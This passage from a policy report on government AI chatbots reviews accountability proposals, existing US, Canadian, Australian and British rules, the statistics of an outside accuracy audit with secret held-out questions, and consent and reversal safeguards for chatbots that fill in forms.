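A right to reach a person would be the most expensive of these proposals. It would build on the advice of the Conference and of Erin Collins at the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions a year, a tenth of its users ask for a person, and each conversation takes ten minutes. The agency would need almost 17,000 hours of staff time, or about 11 full-time employees. If 46% ask, as with the IRS voice bots, it would need about 51 employees.

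Even with a right to talk to a person, people will be left waiting if an agency has too few staff. The number of IRS employees answering debt-collection chats fell from 159 to 127 by July 2025. Even before those cuts, the number of people who gave up before reaching anyone had risen from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024, although the agency's chat data are unreliable.

Contracts can put duties on suppliers. New York's comptroller wanted the city to hold its contractors to their deadlines, budgets and standards. M-25-21 encourages agencies to keep testing AI after they buy it and to make sure suppliers have not trained a model on the test questions. A contract could also require notice before a model changes, a deadline for fixing serious errors and access for outside auditors. Suppliers would probably charge more for these terms. They could also fairly argue that the government wrote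 the prompt and the web pages, so a wrong answer may not be their fault.

Finally, a government could promise to withdraw a chatbot that misses its targets. If accuracy on housing fell below 85% for two weeks, for instance, the chatbot would stop answering housing questions and link to the official pages instead. Users would lose some correct answers but keep the rest of the service. However, officials who want to keep a chatbot can choose an easy target or lower it later, so an outside body should measure its performance.

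The table gives one real failure that each proposal would have caught or limited, and one that it would have missed.

| Proposal | Caught or limited | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark before launch | New York's wrong answer on housing vouchers, a rule dating from 2008 | New York's $15 minimum wage answer, which was right at launch and became wrong in January 2024 |
| Independent audit | The New York technology office's claim of over 95% accuracy | America.gov's refusals on the 2020 election, which came and went within two days |
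| Public error log | New York's answer that shops could refuse cash, still wrong six days after reporters exposed it | GOV.UK Chat's answer about tax on a house given to a sister, which few users would know to report |
| Archive of prompts and versions | The uncertainty over whether someone edited America.gov's instructions | New York's different replies to "kid 5 year old" and "5 year old kid" |
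| Saved transcript | New York's deletion of most chatbot data within 30 days | New York's answer on lockouts, because the landlord would have the transcript and the tenant would never see it |
| Right to reach a person | John McGing's call to Social Security, where the bot kept repeating stock answers | GOV.UK Chat's answer on the heating payment, which gave a pensioner no reason to ask for help |
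| Supplier duties | The IRS's faulty measure of chat length, still unexplained five months after the agency reported it to the supplier | The decision to keep New York's chatbot open, which the city made itself |
| Withdrawal after missed targets | The 22 months that New York's chatbot stayed online after reporters exposed its errors | The IRS chatbot's broken links, because the agency had set no accuracy target to miss |

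### Rules that already exist

M-25-21 is the strongest existing American rule. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that did not.

But the memo defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to services. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably doesn't qualify, because the agency doesn't base decisions on its answers. The memo also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so a scripted chatbot may not count as AI at all. Even if a chatbot is covered, the memo does little for someone harmed by a violation, since it does not "create rights or obligations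 for the public".

Compliance was uneven even among systems that clearly qualified. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 systems and withdrawn four others from active use. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may have been right for the Energy Department's tools, which included Microsoft's office assistant. The General Services Administration, which now operates America.gov, had published an inventory that did not sort its AI by risk.

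The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact systems. In September its inspector general called for better classification (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

M-25-21 also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the rules for a particular system, but the officer must give written reasons, review the waiver every year and publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration service built the Emma chatbot, has a looser policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own directive, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

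Canada's rules have a similar gap. The government's guide to generative AI, first published in 2023, advises federal bodies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to offer another way to get in touch, but it is not binding. A binding directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it does not apply to chatbots that only give information.

Since 2024 Australia has required most federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements and review them at least once a year. Each statement describes how an agency uses and monitors AI, including any AI the public deals with directly. Because a statement covers the whole agency, it does not have to give the accuracy or model version of any particular chatbot.

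An ombudsman may be able to help when a court cannot. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates whether poor administration by a government department caused someone an injustice, and can recommend compensation even if the department broke no law. Complaining is free. But the ombudsman can't force a department to pay, and people have to discover that a chatbot's answer was wrong before they can complain.

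### An audit that outsiders could run

None of these bodies tests public chatbots every week, but an outside group could do so without access to the model. M-25-21 instructs agencies that lack such access to question the AI service and observe its outputs, which anyone can do with a public chatbot. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports both right and wrong answers to 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects.

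A test of that size can expose errors but gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a chatbot answered 33 of 37 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 96%.

The auditor would start with a fixed set of questions. Einarsson and colleagues developed a useful method for writing them, in which they grouped passages from Iceland's public debate by theme and had an LLM write questions from them. Another model checked that each question made sense on its own, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. The final 287 questions included some about common misconceptions. For a general government chatbot, the auditor should also include questions about recently changed rules and rules with important exceptions. Experts would write the correct answers and update them when the law changed.

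The number of questions depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If the auditor asks a new random set of questions each time, the number needed in each round is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.90 - 0.85)^2} \approx 680$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Two rounds would therefore take about 1,360 questions.

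Repeating the same questions is more efficient because some are always easy and others always hard, so the auditor can concentrate on the ones whose marks change. Suppose that 7% of questions go from right to wrong between two rounds and 2% go from wrong to right. Accuracy has still fallen by five points, but about 280 questions now give the same 80% chance of detecting the drop. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer could mark them in about 23 hours. Later rounds would be quicker, since many answers would be nearly the same as before.

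An auditor that tests weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate would see two or three apparent changes a year by chance, so it should rerun the questions before announcing a change. If it misses a real fall one week, it may catch it the next.

A fixed set of questions also gives the operator a reason to correct only those answers and leave similar ones wrong. The auditor could publish 200 of the questions and keep 80 secret. If accuracy rose only on the public questions, the operator would probably have fixed just the answers it knew the auditor would check.

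Political questions need a separate score. The auditor could write 40 pairs of questions, such as how gas prices changed during Joe Biden's first year in office and how they changed during Donald Trump's. It would ask them repeatedly through the week and count refusals and factual errors for each side. Supporters of both parties should help choose the pairs, because a biased set would produce a biased result.

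Every week the auditor would publish the chatbot's answers, apart from those to the secret questions, and list every mark that had changed. The operator would publish a dated list of changes to the model, prompt and guardrails. Anyone could then see if accuracy on benefits questions fell the day after a new model arrived.

The operator might block an auditor who sends hundreds of questions, so a government that wants the audit to work should provide a test account. That account must get the same answers the public gets, and the auditor could check this by asking some of the questions from ordinary phones.

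### When a chatbot files the form

Correct answers are not enough once a chatbot can act for people, as some official systems already do. Since June 2022, an IRS voice bot has let callers who prove their identity set up payment plans and make payments. The agency also plans to let its chatbots see taxpayers' information and make some changes to it, but has announced no date. America.gov's promised forms and applications would extend such actions to many more services.

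Small error rates add up on a form. If a chatbot fills in each of 20 boxes correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 82% of its forms will be entirely right.

The first safeguard is to have the person confirm the form before it is submitted. The system should show the completed form in plain words and mark the entries that the chatbot inferred. If the pensioner who asked about the heating payment had wanted the chatbot to fill in a form, it might have put £33,000 as total income, though that was only the pension. A screen that read "Your total income from all sources is £33,000. Is that right?" would give the pensioner a chance to notice the mistake. Ordinary software should submit the form only after the person presses a button, so that the LLM cannot file anything by itself.

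People would learn to click through these screens if they saw too many of them, so it makes sense to save the most detailed checks for steps that cost money, end a benefit or are hard to undo.

People also need a way to reverse mistakes. Unless a deadline is close, the system could hold a form for a day before sending it so the person can cancel. If the chatbot wrongly withdraws a benefit claim, the agency should restore the claim with its original date so the person loses no payments. Congress already gave similar protection to Social Security applicants misled by staff, and a new rule should cover software as well.

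A record of consent would settle later arguments about who made a mistake. It should contain the exact screen the person saw, what they approved and when, how they proved their identity, and which version of the system they used. The person should get a copy with a receipt number that both staff and the chatbot can look up.

M-25-21 would probably apply more strictly to a chatbot of this kind. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions affecting people's "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits. An agency could still decide that its chatbot falls outside the definition because it only helps people type, but an official would have to put that in writing and the agency would have to publish a summary of the reasons. The agency could also call the chatbot a pilot. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of the requirements,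 but a chatbot that handled applications for the whole country could hardly qualify as one.
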